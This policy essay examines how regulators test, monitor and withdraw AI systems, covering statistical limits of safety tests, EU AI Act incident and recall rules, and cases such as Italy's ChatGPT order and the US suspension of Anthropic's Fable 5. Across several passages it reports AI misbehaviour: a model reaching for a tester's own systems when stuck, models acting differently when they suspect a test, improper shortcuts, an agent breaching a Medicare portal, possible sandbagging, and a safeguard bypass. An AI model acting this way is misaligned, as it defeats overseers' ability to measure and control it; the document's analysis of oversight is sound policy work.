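The numbers are less legally binding than they appear. The security assessment is compulsory, but the standard is labelled GB/T, which means it is recommended. The 90% mark is in the main text, but the bank sizes, sampling rules and refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China document, has doubts about how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid releases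 in China's AI industry.

The 31 risks also do not include a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack or act without supervision, so a Chinese developer could pass every question in this test with a model that AISI would consider dangerous. AISI's tests would reveal little about whether the hiring product treats older applicants fairly.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester gives an AI agent 1,000 independent tasks and it does nothing dangerous in any of them. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the agent fails each task with probability p, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

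(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of completing them all without failing. But a popular product could quickly reach ten million uses, and a 0.3% failure rate would then mean 30,000 failures. The actual rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show whether it is.

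The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as the test grows. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, a tester needs about three million tasks without a failure. For an agent that works for hours on each task, a test of that size would be extremely expensive.

The same arithmetic shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Suppose a law allows one dangerous failure in every 1,000 tasks, and the agent has completed 1,000 without any. A developer that has to prove compliance would still fall short, because it needs about 3,000 tasks without a dangerous failure. But if the regulator has to prove a breach, these results contain no evidence of one.

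A large test can also include too few questions on a particular risk to measure it precisely. A Chinese question bank may contain as few as 50 questions on age discrimination, and a random half of the bank would include about 25 of them. Even if the model answers all 25 well, it could still fail on about 11% of such questions. Similarly, if the hiring product shortlists 20% of 500 older applicants and 20% of 500 younger ones, the true rates could still differ by about five percentage points in either direction. Testing it with pairs of CVs that differ only in age would usually give a more precise answer.

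All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one request are closer to a single trial than to a thousand. Invented CVs may be tidier than real ones, and employers may use the product in languages or professions that nobody tested. The formula is least useful when people are looking for failures. Once someone finds a reliable way round a model's safeguards and publishes it, thousands of others can use it, so the failure rate for ordinary requests no longer measures the danger.

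Models can also get good scores by cheating. In one AISI cyber test, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. AISI searches its records for cheating with an automated monitor, but treats the number of attempts it finds as a minimum because the monitor may miss some. A tester who misses a successful cheat will overestimate the model's skill and may not notice how it behaves when it gets stuck.

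### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models often suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, even a very large number of trials will not show how it behaves when it does not. The evidence so far suggests that this can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with correct and wrong explanations moving them in opposite directions. The gap between tests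 and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

This suggests that OpenAI's agents are safer in use than its tests indicate. But the comparison depends on finding real situations that match the artificial ones, which is difficult, and OpenAI was studying its own products.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with a more worrying result. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was given a task in which it could take an improper shortcut, and it did so in 34% of runs. That rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single test environment.

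The two results conflict less than they first appear to. The sentence given to Fable 5.2 mentioned both the test and its subject, and in OpenAI's study it was also the test's supposed purpose that changed behaviour. A regulator could therefore usefully repeat the same test, giving the model a different explanation of it each time. If the results vary widely, the regulator should put little weight on any one of them.

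Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, looking for signs that it has guessed the purpose of a test or is planning something improper. This method may not keep working. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. In AISI's tests before release, many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

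### The dispute over "safe enough"

A pass-or-fail test needs a limit on acceptable risk, and there is no agreed limit for the most serious risks. The Business Committee pointed out that Britain has not defined one, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments set their own. Scientists may one day be able to estimate how much a model increases the chance of a biological attack, but even a good estimate would not settle how much extra risk is worth taking for faster medical research. Even the hiring product raises this difficulty, since a regulator could compare it with a perfectly fair process or with the biased human recruiters it replaces.

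A rule that allowed no failures would probably keep every current frontier model off the market. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that testers could get round the safeguards of every system they examined. The time they needed to find a general method of doing this rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A regulator could instead set a minimum number of hours, but it would have to justify choosing, for example, ten hours rather than five.

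Critics of compulsory testing can argue from this that officials would be enforcing their personal judgement. Waiting is also risky. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that act late leave people exposed to serious harm.

Supporters of testing reply that a regulator can make reasonable decisions without one universal number, for example through staged release. A developer might first supply an agent to a few vetted customers for 10,000 tasks, then to a larger group for a million, and continue only if nothing serious goes wrong. By the 3/n rule, completing both stages without a serious failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.03% to 0.0003%. Because these tasks would be real, there would also be less reason to worry about artificial tests or a model that behaves well only for examiners.

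EU law already allows a limited form of this. A developer can temporarily test a high-risk system in real conditions without the test counting as a market launch, provided that it follows a plan and meets other safeguards. In July, the EU extended this option to AI in regulated products. The rules normally require participants' informed consent, which is awkward for hiring because an applicant who needs a job may not feel free to refuse.

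Another way is a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Such arguments are useful when trials alone can't practically prove safety, as in aviation. Regulators generally want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Proving this by trial alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so manufacturers also analyze the design and how its parts fail.

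Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies the idea to models that might secretly undermine their developers' control. A developer would have to be able to show four things:

- Training did not reward the model for undermining control.
- Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
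- Monitors would detect reasoning aimed at undermining control.

An ordinary test before launch addresses only the second claim. Assessing the others requires training records, internal logs and evidence about the monitors, which is why Apollo wants outside evaluators to have extensive, long-term access to the company. Apollo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it evaluates models and offers a monitoring product, but the reasoning is sound. The claim about internal use would be especially hard to support. OpenAI had records of its agent entering the Medicare portal in June but did not identify the breach until August.

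Aircraft engineers also understand their designs much better than AI developers understand their models, so a safety case for a frontier model will rest on weaker evidence. Under either method, someone still has to judge whether an argument is convincing or which incidents should stop the next stage. These are smaller decisions than choosing a single limit for all AI, and a regulator can correct them as evidence arrives.

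Staged release depends on detecting harm soon and stopping supply when it appears. That is realistic for an agent that runs on its developer's servers, but much less so for the open-weight biology model, because misuse might be discovered only months later and the developer could not get the copies back. For such a model, the regulator has to decide before the first download how much risk is acceptable.

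## From incident report to withdrawal

Suppose the hiring product has been on sale for six months when its vendor learns that it ranks nurses over 50 below younger nurses with the same experience. The vendor's tests missed this because they included few nursing CVs. To stop the harm, someone has to notice the pattern, trace it to the product and tell whoever can act. EU law has rules for each of these steps, which will apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027.

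### Monitoring after launch

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data about its performance throughout its life. The developer must follow a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documents. For the hiring product, a good plan might require the developer to compare shortlisting rates by age and profession every month and repeat the test with paired CVs after each update. Where relevant, the developer must also study how its system interacts with other AI. For instance, the product might start to favour applicants who write their CVs with chatbots.

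The July 2026 amendments gave developers more freedom over the plan. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template by February 2026. Under the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, it only has to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Vendors of hiring systems will then have three months to prepare.

The vendor's customers hold much of the evidence. Employers know whom they interviewed and hired, but they might not share this information or record applicants' ages. The duty to monitor also excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces, so the developer of a system that profiles suspects may never learn how often the system is wrong.

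### Deadlines and contents of a report

The AI Act defines a serious incident as a system failure that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Age discrimination in hiring is harm of the last kind, so the vendor would have to report it even though nobody was physically hurt.

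Under Article 73, the developer must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. There are also outer limits, which run from the day the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means an unlawful practice that harms people in several member states
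- ten days for a death, although the developer must report immediately once it suspects a link
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

The two-day limit could apply to the hiring product if employers in three countries were using it with the same fault. Because the rule also refers to deployers, the vendor may have only three days left to report the bias if an employer discovers it and waits 12 days before mentioning it.

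California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour deadlines cover only critical safety incidents at frontier developers. Under a separate rule in the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days. Where another EU law already requires equivalent reports, as for medical devices, Article 73 requires additional reports only for breaches of fundamental rights.

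California's SB 53 requires an incident report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Article 73 of the EU AI Act has no such list. It lets the developer submit an incomplete report first if necessary to meet the deadline, and a full one later. The developer must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

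During the investigation, the developer must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This matters more for software than for most products, because a developer can replace the faulty version overnight and leave nothing to examine. A careful developer would save a copy of the old version with its instructions and logs, inform the authorities, and then correct the version that employers are using.

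The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. So for most incidents, up to 22 days can lawfully pass between the discovery of a problem and the first official response.

### Why reports are missed

Incidents often go unnoticed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old records. With the hiring product, each rejection looks ordinary, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of them. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also gives it little reason to look hard for one.

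Someone who notices an event may not think it qualifies. A rejected nurse might not have got the job anyway, and whether the ranking broke discrimination law is a legal question that the vendor's lawyers may answer in its favour. Near misses do not count, because the definition requires actual harm. The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside Article 73 even if it had happened in Europe under the full rules, since it involved internal use and little apparent harm.

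Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. A report can lead to an investigation, and an employer that tells the vendor about biased rankings is admitting that it may have discriminated. The AI Act therefore also lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale, and EU law protects employees who report breaches. Regulators can also learn of problems from the press. Italy's data protection authority opened its inquiry into ChatGPT after press reports of a technical fault, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), and later accused OpenAI of failing to notify it.

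### Five ways to stop a harm

Once the vendor or an authority knows about a problem, it can choose between measures of increasing severity.

| Measure | What happens to the hiring product | Effect on existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The vendor changes the ranking method and tests it again | They receive the new version |
| Restriction | The vendor turns off ranking for nursing jobs, or for certain employers | They lose one feature, or some of them lose access |
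| Suspension | The vendor switches the product off during an investigation | They lose it for a time |
| Withdrawal | The vendor stops supplying new customers | They can keep using their copies |
| Recall | The vendor retrieves or disables every copy | They lose it unless the vendor later restores it |

Withdrawal is milder than suspension in one respect, because it keeps new customers from getting the product but lets existing customers continue to use it. Withdrawing the hiring product would not protect nurses who apply to a hospital that already uses it.

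The least severe measure that stops the harm is usually the best one, but choosing it requires knowing where the fault is. If the bias affects only nursing, a restriction is enough. If the vendor cannot explain the bias, it cannot be confident that teachers and accountants are unaffected, and suspension becomes more reasonable. Correcting the system is also risky, since a change that helps older nurses may harm another group. If the change is a substantial modification, the vendor will also need a new conformity assessment.

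### The EU procedure for AI systems

Article 20 of the AI Act requires the vendor to act without waiting for an order from the authorities. A vendor with reason to think that its high-risk product breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its customers. If the product also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the vendor must investigate the causes and tell the authorities.

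If the vendor does too little, a market surveillance authority can use the procedure in Articles 79 and 81:

1. The authority evaluates the product. If fundamental rights are at risk, it must cooperate with the public body that protects them, such as an equality regulator.
2. If the product breaks the Act, the authority orders the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days.
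3. The vendor must correct every affected product it has supplied in the EU, including those in other countries.
4. If the vendor does not take adequate action, the authority restricts, bans, withdraws or recalls the product in its own country. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states.
5. The Commission and the other countries have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must act against the product too.
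6. If there is an objection, the Commission decides within six months of the notification. Either all member states restrict the product or the first country lifts its measure.

For AI practices that the Act bans outright, the three months become 30 days and the six months become 60 days.

The procedure is fairly quick once an authority has decided, but the authority has no time limit for evaluating the product. An objection could also keep the hiring product off the market in Spain for half a year while it stays on sale in Germany. The authority may have trouble examining the licensed model inside the product because the vendor lacks the relevant information. The authority can then ask the AI Office, which must supply any information the Office considers relevant within 30 days.

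Article 80 covers vendors that avoided the high-risk rules by claiming an exception. If the authority concludes that the product is high-risk, the vendor must bring it into compliance or face a fine and the measures in Article 79. A vendor that deliberately misclassified its product can be fined even if it then complies.

A high-risk product can also meet every requirement and still be dangerous. Article 82 lets the authority order the vendor to remove the risk, and the Commission then reviews whether the order was justified. A system that relies on tests before launch needs this power because a test may have missed the fault. It also stops a vendor from defending a harmful product merely by pointing to its conformity assessment.

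Different rules apply when the same company builds both the model and the system, as with a frontier developer's own chatbot. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the AI Office's larger enforcement role among the main changes made in July. For most of these systems, the AI Office receives the incident reports and can order a withdrawal or recall. It can also fine a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a developer that earns $10 billion a year, the maximum is about $1.4 million a day.

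A national authority that suspects such a chatbot of breaking the Act can ask the AI Office to step in, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long time if the chatbot is harming people. The office can begin sooner, and it can investigate without a request.

### The Commission's power over models

Articles 79 to 82 apply to AI systems. Article 93 gives the Commission a separate power over general-purpose models, and the July amendments left it unchanged. The Commission can "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses, even though "request" makes compliance sound optional.

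The Commission would normally start by requesting documents. If these are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not repeat this condition for withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate".

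Under Article 93, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure. The developer can offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. Most cases will probably end this way, because withdrawing a popular model would disrupt every product that depends on it. The Commission could skip the dialogue in an emergency, but the article sets no deadlines and does not require it to act quickly.

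### What withdrawal means in practice

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop it by refusing requests. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the model's weights (its parameters) never leave those servers. The developer can refuse everyone, or only certain accounts, countries or types of question, and it can restore access just as easily. The "kill switch" bill in the US House would make this ability compulsory.

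Partial restrictions work only if the developer can tell which users they cover. It can estimate a user's country from a network address or payment card, although some users will disguise their location. It rarely knows a user's nationality. The developer may also have to coordinate with other companies that sell access to its model, as Anthropic does through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services in addition to selling access directly. After customers are cut off, the developer still has the weights, so its staff can keep using the model unless the order forbids that too.

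A model inside customers' products is harder to deal with. If the hiring product sends every CV to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can stop the product at once, along with every other product that uses the same model. But if the vendor has installed the whole system on employers' own computers, those copies will keep running after sales stop. To recall them, the vendor needs a remote update, a licence that expires or the cooperation of each employer. A hospital that keeps its recruitment software off the internet would not receive the update. Vendors therefore have to plan for recall before they sell the system.

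Even a complete recall does not reverse decisions the product has already influenced. Employers would have to reconsider the nurses they rejected, which they can do only if they kept the applications and rankings.

The start-up can delete the open-weight biology model from its own page and ask hosting sites to do the same. The model then becomes harder to find, and businesses that want to obey the law will stop using it. But people who have already downloaded the file can run it offline, rename it, copy it or train it further, and nobody has a full list of who they are. A recall requires retrieving or disabling their copies, which the start-up cannot do. It can publish a safer version, but a person who wants the dangerous abilities will keep the old one.

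A regulator therefore needs stronger evidence before an open-weight release. If a model causes harm at a steady rate from launch, then:

total harm = harm per day × days in use

Suppose a regulator can shut down a model that runs on its developer's servers after 30 days, while copies of an open-weight model stay in use for three years. If both cause harm at the same daily rate, the open-weight model does about 36 times as much in total. To keep the totals equal, the regulator could tolerate only about a thirty-sixth of that daily rate from the open-weight model. Real harm is less steady, since misuse may spread as people share techniques or decline as defences improve, but the difference is still likely to be large.

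A developer could gather some of this evidence through a staged release, running the model on its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. That would expose many ordinary faults but reveal less about what people could do after removing the safeguards.

The permanence of open weights also protects users. No government can cut a hospital off from an open-weight model it already runs, whereas American officials cut off Anthropic's customers in a single evening. The argument for strict tests is strongest for models that could help someone cause a disaster, such as an epidemic, and much weaker for a small model whose abilities dozens of others already have.

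### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see other users' information. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of Italian users' personal data. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the legal basis was Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which allows an authority to limit or ban personal data processing.

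The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal database. OpenAI blocked access for users in Italy. The order was about data, but it effectively suspended the whole service there because ChatGPT can hardly answer people without processing what they type.

On 11 April the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI took certain steps by the end of the month, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. The steps included telling people more clearly how it used their data, letting them object to its use in training, and checking users' ages. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

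The legal case took far longer. In its final decision, adopted in November 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the authority found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the judges decided the case on jurisdiction alone, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

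The temporary order had achieved its immediate purpose long before then, because OpenAI changed its service to get its Italian users back. A quick, reversible measure can be very effective, but it also pressures a company to accept conditions that a court might later reject. In this case, no court ever ruled on the authority's main complaints.

### California's suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate on public roads. In August 2023 another state agency allowed it to charge for rides in San Francisco at any time of day. About a week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed.

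On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, with immediate effect. State regulations allow this if the DMV considers the vehicles unsafe for the public or if the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information, and it gave both reasons. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

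Poor information partly explains the 22 days between the crash and the suspension. The DMV said that Cruise did not show it footage of the dragging at their first meeting, and that it learned of this from another agency. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to a federal safety regulator. A company can therefore report an incident on time and still omit the most important fact.

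Stopping the cars was simple because Cruise operated them itself. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused driverless service nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to update their software. The DMV set no end date for the suspension and told Cruise what it had to do to get its permits back. Cruise never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing its cost and growing competition. The suspension was legally reversible, but a company may lose the money and public trust it needs to restart before it can satisfy the regulator.

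### The Commerce Department and Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. The order gave no specific details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the company could not check users' nationality, it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

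The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries and a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology. According to the essay, these probably do not cover ordinary use of a model, because a customer who sends a question and gets an answer never receives the model. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face, but noted that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. A customer's right to use a model may therefore depend on an untested reading of the law. One lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June.

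The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser, said this could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the shutdown denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the department's letter contained no technical findings for outsiders to compare with it.

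The government restored access in stages. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Some partners who had been due to receive Mythos 5, including foreign ones, still had to wait.

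By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which made the product less useful. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The scale would be based on how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. An agreed scale could have narrowed the June dispute to a few questions that testers can answer.

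Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process in Trump's June executive order. That process is officially voluntary, but a developer may not feel free to decline after watching a competitor lose its newest models overnight.

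The order shows how quickly and easily a government can stop a model that runs on its developer's servers, even on weak or disputed evidence. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. Such a process would have to allow for emergencies. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, giving Anthropic the EU's maximum of 15 working days to fix it would have left attackers three weeks to use it.

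## Fairness to developers, users and dependent businesses

EU product law already has a general rule for combining fast action with a fair hearing. Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), applies when authorities police products on sale. An authority must state the exact grounds for any order, send the order to the company without delay, and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. Before deciding, the authority must give the company at least ten working days to make its case. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

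The vendor of the hiring product will have these procedural rights. Article 94 of the AI Act extends them to developers of general-purpose models, according to Prighter's *Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*.

The American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would probably have broken the first rule, because it did not explain the security concern in detail. Urgency can justify acting before a hearing, but it is a poor excuse for withholding the reasons. A developer cannot correct a fault or point out a mistake in the evidence if it does not know what the fault is.

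### The Commission's rules for model developers

The Commission has more detailed rules for its own cases against developers of general-purpose models. It consulted on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026 and adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers had started on 2 August, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

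The Commission must send a developer preliminary findings before fining it. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for more time. Its reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. The developer's own staff receive the documents cited in the findings, with confidential passages redacted. The Commission's full file normally goes only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass its contents to the developer.

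This restriction protects rivals, whose test results might reveal how their models work. It also weakens the defence, because an outside expert who notices an odd result in a confidential document cannot show it to the engineers who built the model and ask whether it makes sense. The expert has one week to ask the Commission for a version that the developer may read.

The developer has no right to see the Commission's internal documents. In a case about a safety test, it would want the exact questions, settings and scoring method to repeat the test. It will receive them if they are in documents that the preliminary findings mention, but the rules do not guarantee a complete record of the test.

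Two trade associations, CCIA Europe (2026) and BSA (2026), wanted stronger protection for developers. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, supported most of the Commission's powers and wanted to widen some of them. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) summarised the March draft.

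| Issue | March draft | Requested changes | Adopted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days, with extensions possible |
| Oral hearing | None | BSA: a right to request one, and an independent hearing officer | None |
| Choice of outside testers | Commission considers their independence | CCIA Europe: a formal right to object; Uuk: public declarations of interest | Developers can raise concerns in writing; testers must declare interests |
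| Logs of the Commission's access to a model | Commission can have them disabled and removed | CCIA Europe and BSA: delete this power | Commission can have them disabled where the integrity and confidentiality of the test require it |
| Emergency measures | Allowed before proceedings open | CCIA Europe: delete, or add a hearing; Uuk: allow them during proceedings too | Allowed before proceedings open |

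The lack of an oral hearing is a weakness, and the optional structured dialogue does not replace a right to be heard in person. When two sides disagree about why a model behaved as it did, questioning an engineer for ten minutes may settle more than 50 pages of argument would. BSA pointed out that competition cases normally have an oral hearing, along with an independent officer who settles procedural disputes.

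The dispute over logs is more evenly balanced. Uuk feared that a developer could watch the Commission's tests and adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe replied that logs are part of a developer's security. BSA said that without logs, a developer cannot check whether testers used their access only for the evaluation. It suggested that both sides agree on a logging procedure in advance. A log that the Commission keeps and hands over after the test would probably satisfy most of these concerns, but the adopted rules do not require one.

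BSA also wanted to bar access to model weights, partly because of the risk of theft. Uuk answered that the evaluator METR, which had tested OpenAI's o3 with limited access, could not rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The European Commission kept the power to demand weights, but it must ask only for access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, and its outside experts must keep what they see secure.

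### Acting before the hearing

Speed and fairness conflict most in emergency orders. Under Article 5(3) of the adopted rules, the Commission can order "interim measures" against a model, including keeping it off the market, before it opens proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, or for safety or other public-interest reasons that the AI Act covers. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act.

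This power would therefore not cover a dangerous model whose developer has met all its duties. Such cases may be rare among the most powerful models, because their developers have a duty to reduce systemic risks and the Commission could treat a serious danger as evidence that they had failed to do so.

CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had no right to create the power. It said that EU law allows interim measures only against AI systems, and that a regulation implementing the AI Act cannot add to the Act. The Commission can answer that Article 93 of the Act already lets it request the withdrawal of a model. But a request at the end of an investigation is different from an order before one begins, and the first developer to receive such an order will have good reason to ask the EU courts to annul it. A court case does not automatically suspend the order, but the developer can ask the court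 to suspend it.

CCIA Europe also complained that the clause included no right to be heard. The adopted clause still does not mention one, but the general rights in Article 18 should apply, so the developer would get a hearing afterwards. The weakness is the timing, because "as soon as possible" could mean three days or three months, and Article 5(3) sets no end date for an interim order.

American law on medical devices has a firmer timetable. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause death or serious harm, it orders the maker to immediately stop distributing it and tells hospitals to stop using it. The maker is entitled to an informal hearing within ten days, and the agency can extend its order to a recall only after offering that hearing. This sequence suits AI that runs on its developer's servers, because the authority can stop supply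 quickly and restore it if the developer wins the hearing. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders would have a similar effect in the United States.

Uuk wanted the opposite change, so that the Commission could also order interim measures after opening proceedings. Investigations of complex models are likely to be slow, and a new danger may appear during one. The Commission did not adopt this suggestion, so it has an incentive to delay opening a case while it considers whether it needs an emergency order.

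### The later draft for AI systems

A second set of rules will cover AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. These are mainly systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The July amendments to the EU's AI Act already require the office to send preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. Companies can see the file and have the rights in Article 18. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

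The Commission published a draft of the remaining details on 12 October 2026. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that, once again, only a company's outside advisers could see the full file. The AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. If a company broke the rules in January 2028 and in December 2032 received a request that restarted the period, the office could fine it until December 2037. By then, the company may have retired the model and lost the staff who tested it.

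The rules for model developers have the same mechanism. CCIA Europe had asked for an investigation to pause the clock instead of restarting it. Uuk supported restarts because complex investigations take time. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the October draft too, and asked for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information and for equal treatment over time limits. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

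The hiring product would normally be outside both sets of rules because its vendor built neither the model nor a large platform. A national authority would handle the case under Article 18 and its country's appeal procedures.

### Large and small, domestic and foreign

The July amendments let small companies use a simplified form for their technical documents and scale their quality checks to their size. Their products must still give people the same level of protection, which is fair to applicants who don't know how large the vendor is.

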